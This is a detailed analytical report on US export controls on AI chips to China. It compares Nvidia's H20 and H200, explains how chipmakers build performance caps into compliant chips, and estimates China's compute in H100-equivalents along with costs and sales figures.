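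The H200's advantage over the H20 is largest in pretraining. If H200s run as efficiently as H800s, the earlier estimates for a model like Hunyuan-Large imply that one H200 would replace five to nine H20s. The H200 also has the full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, so its owners wouldn't need to work around slow links as DeepSeek did on the H800. Since the H200 is at least as good as the H20 in all four resources, only price, power or availability could make the H20 the better choice.

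### Why twice the memory bandwidth added so little

Researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg compared the H200 with the H100 in *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026). They trained and ran Llama 3 8B on four-chip servers, varied each chip's power limit, and reported the results in tokens per second.

| Power limit | Pretraining, H100 | Pretraining, H200 | Inference, H100 | Inference, H200 |
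|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 W | 9,699 | 8,915 | 781 | 572 |
| 400 W | 24,853 | 22,286 | 1,833 | 1,804 |
| 700 W | 30,271 | 34,107 | 2,191 | 2,418 |

At 700 W, the H200 was 13% faster than the H100 in pretraining and 10% faster in inference. The H100 tested was an unusual version with 94 GB of memory and only 2.4 TB/s of bandwidth, half that of the H200.

(The study labels these figures as per chip, which can't be right for pretraining. At six operations per weight per token, 34,107 tokens per second would take about 1,640 TFLOPS, well above the H200's 16-bit peak of 989. If the figure is for all four chips, each ran at about 41% of its peak, which is a normal rate. The ratio between the H200 and the H100 is the same either way.)

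The small gain in pretraining is consistent with the roofline rule. Most of the work depends on arithmetic speed, which is the same on both chips. Steps that do less arithmetic per byte, such as updating the weights, benefit from faster memory. If such steps took up about 23% of the H100's time, doubling the bandwidth would explain the whole 13% gain. The true share may be smaller, because each chip ran the largest batch it could handle reliably, and the H200 has room for larger ones.

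Power also limited the H200's speed. The H200 and H100 had the same power limit, and the H200 was slower at 200 and 400 W. Near 700 W, the H100's speed was levelling off but the H200's was still rising, so *AI Application Benchmarking* suggests that the H200 could benefit from a higher limit.

The inference result is more surprising, since decode usually depends on memory bandwidth. But the H100's output more than doubled between 200 and 400 W, which suggests that arithmetic took up much of the time. Large batches or long prompts would explain this.

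Llama 3 8B is also too small to show the main benefit of the H200's memory, because its weights leave plenty of room on either chip. With the 70-billion-weight model, an ordinary 80 GB H100 has room for only 7 requests of 4,096 tokens, while the H200 has room for 52 and could produce about six times as many tokens per second. The benchmark shows that faster memory adds little when a job fits with room to spare, but it isn't a general measure of the H200's advantage. In the same study, the largest gain at 700 W was 45%, for training the ResNet-50 image classifier.

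The H20 was not tested, but its peak speed of 148 TFLOPS would limit one chip to about 3,080 training tokens per second on this model, even if its arithmetic units were never idle. Each H200 processed about 8,500 in practice.

TPP can be a poor way to compare chips from different makers, as AMD's MI300X shows. It has 32% more TPP than the H200, more memory and a higher power limit of 750 W, but it reached 16,843 tokens per second in pretraining, about half the H200's rate. The researchers attribute this to AMD's less mature software. The MI325X is close to the MI300X in arithmetic speed, so a buyer with similar software would probably get less from it than its place at the top of the permitted range suggests.

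### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use uncapped chips by renting them in other countries. They needed a licence to ship the chips to their own foreign subsidiaries, because a requirement from November 2023 covers those too, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains. But BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. A data center in a third country could therefore buy advanced chips and let Chinese customers use them remotely, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

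An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to the chips. BIS (2026) says the aim is to treat such access more like physical shipments, which were already controlled. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

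The rule also applies to data centers that start serving such customers after receiving the chips. Data centers that were already doing so above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. To prevent smuggling and resale, BIS also extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted many American-owned buyers.

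Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H200s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had about 32 million, so a data center would need a licence to rent a cluster of that size to a company. The company could still rent 758 H200s without one, and at DeepSeek's efficiency they would train DeepSeek-V3 in about five months instead of two. Customers might also split their work across several unlinked data centers. That would be fairly easy for inference, where each copy of the model runs separately, but much harder for a large training run, whose chips have to exchange data constantly.

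The November rule doesn't appear to have changed the chip thresholds or the H200 policy, since neither is among the main changes Morrison Foerster lists. The rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the Trump administration had never enforced.

A compliant chip's weaknesses matter less to a developer that can rent better chips abroad. The developer can avoid the extra cost of pretraining on H20s by training on rented H100s or newer chips, then bring the finished weights home and serve its users on H20s. In that case, the H20's slow arithmetic affects only the work that has to stay in China, for example because the training data cannot leave the country.

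Without large-scale rentals, the developer must train on the chips it can buy at home. Slow arithmetic then lengthens every training run, and a run that needs several thousand H20s can need fewer than a thousand H200s. If BIS enforces the November rule strictly, an H200 licence becomes more valuable to Chinese developers, and the chip thresholds have more effect on what they can train. But existing rentals can continue until at least February, and the rule may still change because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

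## How a performance cap is built into a chip

Chipmakers often had only weeks or months to respond to a new export threshold. That was too little time to develop a new processor, so they lowered the specifications of designs they had already finished. They could do this in several ways.

| Method | Thresholds it can affect | How permanent it is | Cost to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling cores | TPP and performance density | Permanent if done with fuses | Silicon that does no work |
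| Slowing the matrix units | TPP and performance density | Depends on where the limit is set | Silicon that does less work |
| Disabling links | Interconnect limits of 2022 and 2025 | Permanent if done with fuses | Very little |
| Lowering the clock speed | TPP and performance density | Depends on where the limit is set | Slows the rest of the core too |
| Fitting different memory | Memory bandwidth limits of 2025 and 2026 | Fixed when the maker assembles the chip | The maker must decide early |
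| Limits in firmware or drivers | Potentially any of these | The maker can change them later | Almost nothing |

Makers usually disable part of a chip by burning tiny electronic fuses in it after testing. The chip reads the fuses when it starts up and leaves the marked parts switched off. Makers do this to uncapped chips as well, because a few spare cores let them sell dies with small defects. The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia's "Hopper" GPU Architecture* counts 512 matrix units on the A100's die, of which Nvidia activates 432, and 576 on the H100's, of which it activates 528.

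Nvidia, AMD and Intel have published little about how they capped their chips for China, so most of what follows is inferred from specifications.

### Links on the A800, H800 and Gaudi 2

NVLink consists of separate 50 GB/s links, 12 on the A100 and 18 on the H100. The A800 and H800 both have an NVLink speed of 400 GB/s, exactly what eight links provide, so Nvidia probably made them by disabling four of the A100's links and ten of the H100's.

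Nvidia told AI Business that the A800's hardware itself keeps the chip within the export limit (*Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*). That suggests a physical change, which would also fit the 2022 rule, because the rule did not count slowdowns that programming could reverse. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed, without giving evidence, that Nvidia had used a lock like the one that slowed cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards.

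The timing shows that the A800 uses existing A100 dies. The US government first restricted the A100 in late August 2022, and the A800 went into production in the third quarter, according to an Nvidia statement reported by Euronews (2022). A new die would have taken longer, since wafer processing alone takes around three months at this level of technology.

Nvidia cut more links than it had to. With ten links, the A800 would have had 500 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 564 GB/s in total, still under the limit of 600. The H800 could have kept nine links. Intel's published specifications don't show whether the three Ethernet ports missing from the Chinese Gaudi 2 were disabled on the chip or left unconnected on the module.

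Disabling links costs the maker little, because they occupy a small part of the die and the chip keeps its full arithmetic speed.

### Why 78 cores do not explain the H20's speed

The H20's core count of 78 comes from a Geekbench entry. Nvidia has never disclosed the number, as Mujtaba notes. If that count is correct, the missing cores explain only part of the H20's lost speed. The table shows how fast the H20 would be if it differed from the H100 only in core count. The H100 figures, converted to dense speeds where necessary, come from Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*.

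| Type of arithmetic | H100 (TFLOPS) | Expected with 78 cores | H20 (TFLOPS) | H20 as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 32-bit | 67 | 40 | 44 | 111% |
| Matrix, TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 494 | 292 | 74 | 25% |
| Matrix, 16-bit | 989 | 585 | 148 | 25% |
| Matrix, 8-bit | 1,979 | 1,169 | 296 | 25% |
| General, 64-bit | 34 | 20 | 1 | 5% |

The H20 runs all three matrix formats at a quarter of the expected speed, but its general 32-bit arithmetic is slightly faster than expected. A lower clock speed can't be the reason, because to limit 78 otherwise normal cores to 148 TFLOPS, Nvidia would have had to run them at about 0.46 GHz, which would have cut their general 32-bit speed to 9 TFLOPS.

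Nvidia must therefore have limited the matrix units specifically. Each core has four, according to Wccftech. Nvidia may have disabled three of the four or slowed them all to a quarter of their normal speed. The second seems more likely, because Hopper's main matrix instruction normally uses all four units together, but no published source confirms either. The 64-bit figure shows that Nvidia can also slow one number format much more than the others, as it did on the H800.

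The 32-bit speed raises a small doubt about the core count. Lockwood lists 1.98 GHz as the H100's clock speed for this kind of arithmetic. At that speed, 78 cores would reach 39.5 TFLOPS, and it would take about 87 to reach the H20's 44. Either the H20 runs at a higher clock speed or the Geekbench count is too low. If the H20 has more cores, Nvidia must have slowed each core's matrix units even further.

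Fewer cores and slower matrix units together put the H20 just under the TPP limit of 2,400. Each core provides about 1.9 TFLOPS at 16 bits, and cores come in pairs on this die. With 80 cores, the H20 would have a TPP of 2,429, so 78 is the most that Nvidia could have kept at that speed per core.

Nvidia could also have reached nearly the same TPP with 20 cores at full speed, but the chip would have been much worse. Besides matrix arithmetic, cores fetch data from memory and perform the steps between matrix multiplications. To use the H20's full memory bandwidth, each of the 20 cores would have had to take in 200 GB/s, about eight times as much as a core on the H100. General 32-bit speed would have fallen to about 10 TFLOPS. Nvidia instead slowed the matrix units, which lowered TPP but kept most of what the chip needs for decode.

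AMD had the same choice with the MI308. If it only disabled compute units, it could have kept just 4 to 9 or so of the 38 active on each of the MI300X's eight compute dies. It may instead have slowed the matrix arithmetic, as Nvidia did.

### Clock speed, power and firmware

Lowering the clock speed is a poor way to make a performance cut as large as the H20's. An H100 would have to run at less than 0.28 GHz to get under a TPP of 2,400, and everything else in its cores would slow down in proportion. A lower clock is much more practical for a chip only slightly over a limit, as the A100 was in 2022.

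A power limit can slow a chip in use without changing its TPP. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) found that matrix arithmetic on an H800 card slowed down when the matrices held random values, and warned users to take the card's power limit into account. TPP depends on the theoretical peak speed, which a power limit doesn't change, so halving the power of the Gaudi 3 module for China would not by itself have met the export rule. Intel must also have lowered the peak speed, by reducing the clock or the amount of arithmetic per cycle, and the lower power may be a result of that.

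Under the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security assumes that a chip's theoretical peak is the highest speed its maker advertises, but real chips sometimes run faster. In the same benchmarks, the RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded its official peak, probably because its clock speed rose above the one Nvidia used to calculate that peak. The January 2026 policy for the H200 is stricter because it requires an independent laboratory to test samples from every shipment.

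Software limits are generally less durable than physical ones. A maker can add them at almost no cost, even to finished stock, but would struggle to prove that a chip can never exceed them. No published evidence shows that any of the compliant chips relies on firmware or drivers alone. A reader's comment under Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well* says that Nvidia has long used fuses. This is the most direct statement available on how the H20's cores are limited, and it is weak evidence, although it matches normal industry practice.

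### Changing the memory

Makers had no reason to cut memory until the limits of April 2025. On chips with HBM, they have to decide on the cut early, because the HBM stacks are mounted next to the processor on a shared base and cannot practically be removed later. In May 2025 Nvidia planned a weaker H20, which had less HBM according to Tom's Hardware and would therefore have required newly assembled chips. Nvidia could have slowed the memory on finished H20s or switched some of it off, but it would still have paid for all six stacks.

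Ordinary graphics memory is more flexible because the maker solders it to the circuit board after packaging the processor, so Nvidia could leave four memory chips off the RTX 6000D without changing the processor's package.

### Disabled circuits and performance density

The H20 stays below the performance density limit only if its disabled circuits count towards the die area. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), the Bureau says that companies should count the whole logic die, including any memory built into it, but leave out HBM.

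Neither the 2023 rule nor these answers mention disabled circuits, but the inference that such circuits count is strong because nobody can separate a disabled core from its die.

Chipmakers also benefit because built-in memory counts toward a chip's area. The 96 MB of cache on Intel's Gaudi 3 makes the chip faster in practice but lowers its performance density, because it adds area without adding TPP.

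The Bureau also confirmed in its answers that when a maker stacks logic dies, as AMD does in the MI300X, the area of every level counts. AMD could have lowered the MI308's TPP by using fewer compute dies, but that would also have reduced the counted area. Disabling units on all eight dies keeps the area the same.

### What a capped chip costs to make

Reusing a die saves the cost of designing another. *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) points out that each die has a fixed number of cores and that changing that number adds substantial one-off engineering costs. The density limit also ruled out a smaller die for the H20, which gave Nvidia a second reason to keep the full-size one.

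The design savings come with a high manufacturing cost per chip. The H20 probably costs at least as much to make as the H100, because it has a full-size die and apparently an extra stack of HBM. Yet buyers in China paid only about 35% as much for an H20 as for an H800, by Zhu and colleagues' figures. The H800 also costs about as much to make as an H100, but it kept full arithmetic speed and could sell for a high price.

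The H20 also needs CoWoS, the packaging process that joins a processor to its HBM. CoWoS capacity was scarce in late 2023. Patel and colleagues had expected it to catch up with demand around mid-2024, but dropped that forecast after learning about the H20. As long as packaging was the bottleneck, each H20 used capacity that could have gone to an H100. The L20 and L2 don't need CoWoS, which makes them cheaper to produce and easier to supply.

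Selling partly defective dies could offset some of this cost. According to Spheron, a cloud provider, Nvidia's H100 module needs 132 working cores, and dies that fall short can become PCIe cards with 114. A die with 100 working cores has too few for either, but it could become an H20.

Probably few dies are too defective to sell as either version of the H100. If the manufacturing process leaves one defect per 10 cm² of silicon, a plausible rate for a mature process, an H100 die would have 0.8 defects on average. At least 31 of its cores would have to fail to make it unfit for both versions, which is very unlikely unless defects hit circuits that many cores share. Some dies may work but use too much power to sell as H100s. Even so, most H20s probably contain dies that Nvidia could have sold as H100s.

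The H20 needs more of the die's memory system to work than the H100 does. Mujtaba lists 60 MB of cache for the H20, the full amount on the die, while the H100 uses 50 MB and ten of the die's 12 memory controllers. This supports the inference that the H20 has six HBM stacks. It also means that a die with a faulty memory controller could become an H100 but not an H20.

### Why the stock is hard to resell

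Once a maker has burned the fuses and attached the memory, it cannot turn a compliant chip back into an uncapped one. If the rules change, which may happen with little warning, it has to find another buyer for the chip as it is. In October 2023, the US government told Nvidia that a new export rule due to take effect in mid-November applied immediately to several products, including the A800 and H800 (Fortune, 2023).

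The H20 had the same problem in April 2025, when the new licence requirement led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge. Sternlicht (2025), in *Nvidia's chips are among the world's hottest commodities*, asked analysts and supply-chain researchers why Nvidia did not sell the chips elsewhere. One researcher said the chips would need "a lot of expensive tweaking". Another pointed to the cost of retesting them and qualifying them for new customers.

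The technical obstacles seem exaggerated. H20s run the same kind of software as H100s in similar eight-chip servers, and they are good at decode. Price is a more convincing explanation. Matthew Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told Sternlicht that customers outside China would choose something better, and that a deep discount could take sales from Nvidia's other products. For work limited by arithmetic speed, buyers would also have to pay for extra servers and electricity.

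The A800 and H800 should have been easier to sell elsewhere, because they kept full arithmetic speed and many jobs are little affected by slower links between chips.

Nvidia had expected a $5.5 billion charge for the H20, but reduced it by about $1 billion by reusing materials. These were probably parts it had not yet assembled, such as memory stacks and dies whose cores it had not yet disabled.

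## Counting compliant fleets in H100-equivalents

Chinese companies use A800s, H800s and H20s alongside Huawei's chips, smuggled Nvidia chips and rented capacity abroad. To add all this up, analysts convert each chip into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work by a stated measure. The choice of measure changes the result a little for most chips, but it can change the H20's by a factor of ten.

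### From sales figures to H100-equivalents

The conversion is a sum over all the types of chip in the fleet:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (speed of the chip / speed of the H100)

The research group Epoch AI, which maintains the most detailed public database of AI chip sales, compares chips by their highest rated speed in formats of 8 bits or more, according to its *Methodology*. An H20 is rated at 296 trillion operations per second and an H100 at 1,979 trillion, so an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100. An H800 counts as a full H100, an A800 as 0.32, and the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese chip designer Cambricon, as 0.26. The choice of format changes the count for some chips. Intel's uncapped Gaudi 3 is equally fast at 8 and 16 bits, while the H100 is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so a Gaudi 3 counts as 0.93 of an H100 at 8 bits and 1.86 at 16.

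The number of chips is harder to find, because makers rarely disclose it. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides revenue by price. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products was $102.3 billion, about 13% of it from the H20. At an average price of $12,200, that is 1.09 million H20s, or 163,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's price range of $10,000 to $15,000 gives a range of 133,000 to 199,000 H100-equivalents. The method seems to work reasonably well. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, and the method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million.

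Estimates for Huawei are much shakier. The US Commerce Department put its 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI sides with SemiAnalysis and arrives at 530,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, up from 180,000 in 2024. Its 90% range for 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000, which is narrower than the disagreement between its sources. If the Commerce Department were right, the total could not be much above 150,000. (Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely in China.)

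### Estimates of China's total

In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put China's share of the performance of known AI supercomputers at 15% and the United States' share at about 75%. Epoch AI's *AI chips* has a newer estimate, which uses customs records and covers AI chips in general. It estimates that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

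Epoch AI also estimates that the chipmakers it tracks had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A tenth of that would be 2 million, and China's stock has grown since. For comparison, Broadcom shipped Google's AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

These figures count chips by where they are. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia are left out of China's total, even if the company trains its best model on them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that puts China's remote access to foreign clouds at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out in October, before the US rule on remote access. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts the compute a developer uses separately from the compute it owns, which avoids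 the problem for individual companies.

Smuggling adds more uncertainty. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Even physical counts of chips can be disputed. Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents chips to Chinese customers, and could not find about 50,000 of at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

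*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) instead measures the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China by power, at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That corresponds to 2.1 million H100s if the figure covers only the chips, at 700 W each, or closer to 1 million if it also covers the rest of the servers and the cooling. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the total in H100-equivalents could be higher than either number.

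### One million H20s by every measure

The example fleet here has one million H20s, about as many as Nvidia is thought to have shipped in 2024. The measured rates for rollouts and training come from the comparison of H20s with H800s in *AReaL-Hex*, with each H800 counted as an H100. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 compare Ant Group's H20s with H100s run by LMSYS and H800s run by DeepSeek.

| Measure | H100-equivalents |
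|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 1,200,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,190,000 |
| NVLink bandwidth | 1,000,000 |
| Generating rollouts, measured | 950,000 |
| Maximum power | 570,000 |
| Decode with DeepSeek-R1, measured | 240,000 to 365,000 |
| Peak arithmetic speed | 150,000 |
| Training, measured | 110,000 |

The standard figure of 150,000 is near the bottom of the table. It is a fair guide to training, though about a third too high, but it is too low for every kind of text generation.

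Whether Huawei or Nvidia was the more important supplier to China can depend on the measure. By arithmetic throughput, Huawei's 2024 output of 180,000 H100-equivalents was worth more than a million H20s. By memory bandwidth, the H20s were far ahead. Huawei made about 450,000 chips that year, and they would have needed 8.9 TB/s each, nearly twice the bandwidth of an H200, to match the million H20s.

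Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of the H200s that Nvidia has sold under the 2026 licences have entered mainland China. Together, they have the arithmetic speed of 267,000 H20s but the memory bandwidth of just 48,000.

### How the mix of work changes the total

Few developers only train or only generate, so a realistic total has to combine the two rates. An ordinary weighted average overstates it. If H100s would spend 90% of their time on a job doing rollouts and 10% training, weighting 950,000 and 110,000 by those shares gives 866,000 H100-equivalents. But H20s are so slow at training that nearly half of them would have to be assigned to it.

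The correct formula adds up the time each part takes:

H100-equivalents = number of H20s / (generation share / 0.95 + training share / 0.11)

The shares are those of an H100 fleet's time. For one million H20s:

| Training share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 0% | 950,000 |
| 10% | 539,000 |
| 25% | 327,000 |
| 50% | 197,000 |
| 75% | 141,000 |
| 100% | 110,000 |

A small amount of training therefore removes most of the H20's advantage. Even these totals may be too high. In *AReaL-Hex*, training took a little under a quarter of the H800s' time. For that share, the formula gives about 350,000 H100-equivalents per million H20s, but clusters made up only of H20s achieved just 170,000 to 230,000 over the whole job.

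When a developer owns several kinds of chip, adding up the H100-equivalents of each kind also misses the gain from pooling them, whichever measure the count uses. In a job that is 25% training, one million H20s do the work of 327,000 H100s on their own, and 200,000 H800s do the work of 200,000, for a total of 527,000. If the developer pools them, the H800s can only train, while about 727,000 of the H20s generate and the other 273,000 help with training. Together they do the work of 920,000 H100s, 75% more than the separate totals combined. This ignores the time needed to send new weights between the two groups.

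### What it costs to match 1,000 H100s

H100-equivalents leave out what it costs to install and run the chips. A cluster of H20s that matches 1,000 H100s needs more servers and, for training or for decode with DeepSeek-R1, more network equipment and power as well. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- An H100 costs $28,200 and an H20 costs $12,200, Epoch AI's central estimates for 2024.
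- The rest of an eight-chip server costs $75,000 for either chip. This is the difference between SemiAnalysis's 2023 prices for a whole H100 server ($270,000) and for the eight chips in it ($195,000).
- An H100 server has eight 400-gigabit network ports and an H20 server has four, as at Ant Group. Each port costs $2,500, including its share of switches and cables.
- The chips run at maximum power around the clock for four years. The rest of each server draws 4 kW, cooling adds 30%, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

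The port cost, the 4 kW figure, the cooling share and the electricity price are round numbers chosen for the example. The number of H20s is calculated from the measured rates, then rounded up to fill whole servers. For DeepSeek-R1, the table uses the comparison with LMSYS's H100s.

| | 1,000 H100s | H20s, training | H20s, rollouts | H20s, DeepSeek-R1 decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 9,096 | 1,056 | 4,136 |
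| Servers | 125 | 1,137 | 132 | 517 |
| Network ports | 1,000 | 4,548 | 528 | 2,068 |
| Power with cooling (MW) | 1.6 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Purchase cost ($ million) | 40 | 208 | 24 | 94 |
| Electricity, four years ($ million) | 4 | 30 | 3 | 14 |
| Total ($ million) | 44 | 237 | 28 | 108 |

A buyer of H20s pays 5.3 times as much to match the H100s in training, but 38% less to match them in generating rollouts. Serving DeepSeek-R1 costs 2.4 times as much on H20s as on H100s, or 1.6 times as much if the comparison is with DeepSeek's own H800s.

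The results change only moderately with chip prices and hardly at all with electricity prices. The table gives the cost of the H20 cluster as a multiple of the H100 cluster's.

| Assumption | Training | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.3 | 0.62 |
| H20 at $10,000, H100 at $32,000 | 4.5 | 0.52 |
| H20 at $15,000, H100 at $25,000 | 6.4 | 0.74 |
| Electricity at 4 cents | 5.3 | 0.61 |
| Electricity at 16 cents | 5.5 | 0.64 |

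For rollouts, the H20 stays cheaper until its price reaches about $28,200, the same as the H100's. For training, H20s would be more expensive even if Nvidia gave them away, because the servers, network and electricity would still cost $126 million, nearly three times the total for the H100s. This holds even under the more favourable assumption used earlier for pretraining, that H20s reach 50% of their peak speed and H800s 40%. The buyer then needs about 5,350 H20s and pays 3.1 times as much, or 1.7 times if the chips are free.

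The weakest assumption is probably that the rest of the server costs the same for both chips, since an H20 server has fewer network cards and needs less power. Under that assumption, an installed H100 costs 1.7 times as much as an installed H20 over four years. StepFun's rent for the H800 is 2.5 times its rent for the H20. At those rents, matching the H100s with H20s would cost 3.6 times as much for training and 58% less for rollouts. The H20s still cost more for training and less for rollouts, but they compare considerably better than under the original assumption.

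Electricity accounts for only 10 to 13% of the total in each case, so its price matters little. The supply of power could matter more for a very large site. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has up to 286 MW for computing equipment, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). That much power could run 238,000 H100s or 318,000 H20s. The H20s would generate rollouts as fast as 302,000 H100s but train only as fast as 35,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye describe energy as abundant in China, so chips are likely to run out before power does.

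### The cost of coordinating more chips

By peak speed alone, 6,686 H20s would match 1,000 H100s in training. At the measured rate, it would take about 9,100. Most of the extra 2,400 chips make up for the efficiency lost by spreading the work over more hardware. But *AReaL-Hex* measured the rate on fewer than a hundred H20s, and a cluster of thousands has further losses.

One is the averaging of gradients. Suppose the developer trains a model with 14 billion weights and updates it after every 16 million tokens, with each server training on different text. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s need 3.4 seconds of arithmetic per update. The gradients occupy 28 GB, and with the ring method each server sends nearly twice that. This takes 0.14 seconds with eight network cards and 0.28 seconds with four, so the time lost rises from 4% to 8% if the software can't overlap the communication with the arithmetic.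 A buyer could avoid most of this increase by fitting eight cards to each H20 server, but would need another 4,548 ports.

Hardware failures are probably as important. A fault in one chip can stop the whole training run, which then restarts from its last saved state. If each chip causes a stop once in five years on average, a cluster of 1,000 H100s stops about every 44 hours and a cluster of 9,096 H20s about every 5 hours. If each restart takes 20 minutes, the H100s lose less than 1% of their time and the H20s lose 7%. These failure figures are only illustrative, but the number of stops always grows in proportion to the number of chips. Both losses together would add roughly 10% to the number of H20s needed.

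Inference avoids nearly all of this because each server or small group of servers holds its own copy of the model, so a fault affects only the requests on that copy.

### What a single number hides

Even for decode alone, the performance ratio between two chips is not fixed. The clearest recent evidence comes from comparing Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B200, an uncapped Blackwell chip. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a column on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, takes both chips' speeds from charts that DeepSeek published for the same model on 64 chips of each kind.

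| Requests per chip | Ascend 950DT (tokens per second) | B200 (tokens per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

The Ascend has 18% of the B200's peak 8-bit speed and about half its memory bandwidth. A million Ascends could count as 180,000 B200s by peak 8-bit speed, 360,000 when serving large batches, or 930,000 when serving small ones. According to the column, DeepSeek's service probably runs at around 64 requests per chip, because users get 138 tokens per second and the chart shows about 130 at that batch size. That would make the Ascend worth a little under half a B200 for decode. In prefill, it reached about 37% of the B200's rate at every batch size tested.

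Operators choose the batch size according to how fast each user's text must arrive, so a fleet's capacity depends on the service it provides. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72, total output rose from 804 tokens per second with five requests at once to 48,929 with 1,536, while each user's speed fell from 161 tokens per second to 32.

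Epoch AI has started to publish a separate measure for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) introduced an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and that uses Nvidia's GB300 as its unit instead of the H100. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, reports that worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold by this index, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The H20 should score well above 0.15 of an H100 on an index of this kind, though any single number per chip still depends on an assumed mix of work.

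### Why the simple count is still useful

A count based on peak arithmetic has advantages. Anyone can reproduce it from a datasheet, and unlike a measured ratio, it doesn't change when someone writes better software. Dege and colleagues, for example, nearly tripled the H20's useful attention speed in one test just by rearranging a multiplication. The count also tracks training performance fairly well, which is useful because analysts often want to know who can train the largest models.

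Counting a million H20s by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic adds about 1 million H100-equivalents. That is 5% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025, which is less than the uncertainty in the number of chips. But nearly all the H20s went to China, where the same change would raise a total of 2 million by about half. An estimate of China's capacity should therefore give totals by both arithmetic and memory bandwidth, which requires only one more figure from each datasheet.

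## What Chinese buyers bought and paid

Sales are another measure of how useful the compliant chips were. Chinese companies bought roughly $18 billion worth of H20s in the about 14 months before the United States began requiring a licence for them. The stronger H200 has earned Nvidia far less in China, because by the time the United States allowed its sale, the Chinese government was restricting purchases too.

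### Sales before the licence requirement

Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong, including gaming cards and other products, was $10.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024. The A800 and H800 were on sale for most of that year. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024. They were buying partly because they expected new US restrictions, which came that October, before the 2024 deliveries were due.

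Nvidia's revenue from China rose to $17.1 billion the next year, the H20's first year on sale. Epoch AI's estimate implies that the H20 brought in about $13.3 billion of this. The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but by that estimate it accounted for about a tenth of Nvidia's total revenue that year, which was $130.5 billion.

| Period | Product | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
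| Fiscal year to January 2025 | H20 | about $13.3 billion |
| Late January to 9 April 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion |
| Late April to July 2025 | H20 | none |
| August to October 2025 | H20 | about $50 million |
| Late July to October 2026 | Licensed Hopper chips | $2.4 billion |

H20 sales sped up in early 2025. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in the ten weeks before the licence requirement, or about $440 million a week, up from an average of $256 million a week over the previous year. It reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter. Its $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and related orders was almost as large as its revenue from the ones it had sold.

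### The H20's return in 2025

Three months after halting H20 exports, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume them (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In August, officials said they expected the government to receive 15% of the H20 revenue, the same share as for AMD's MI308.

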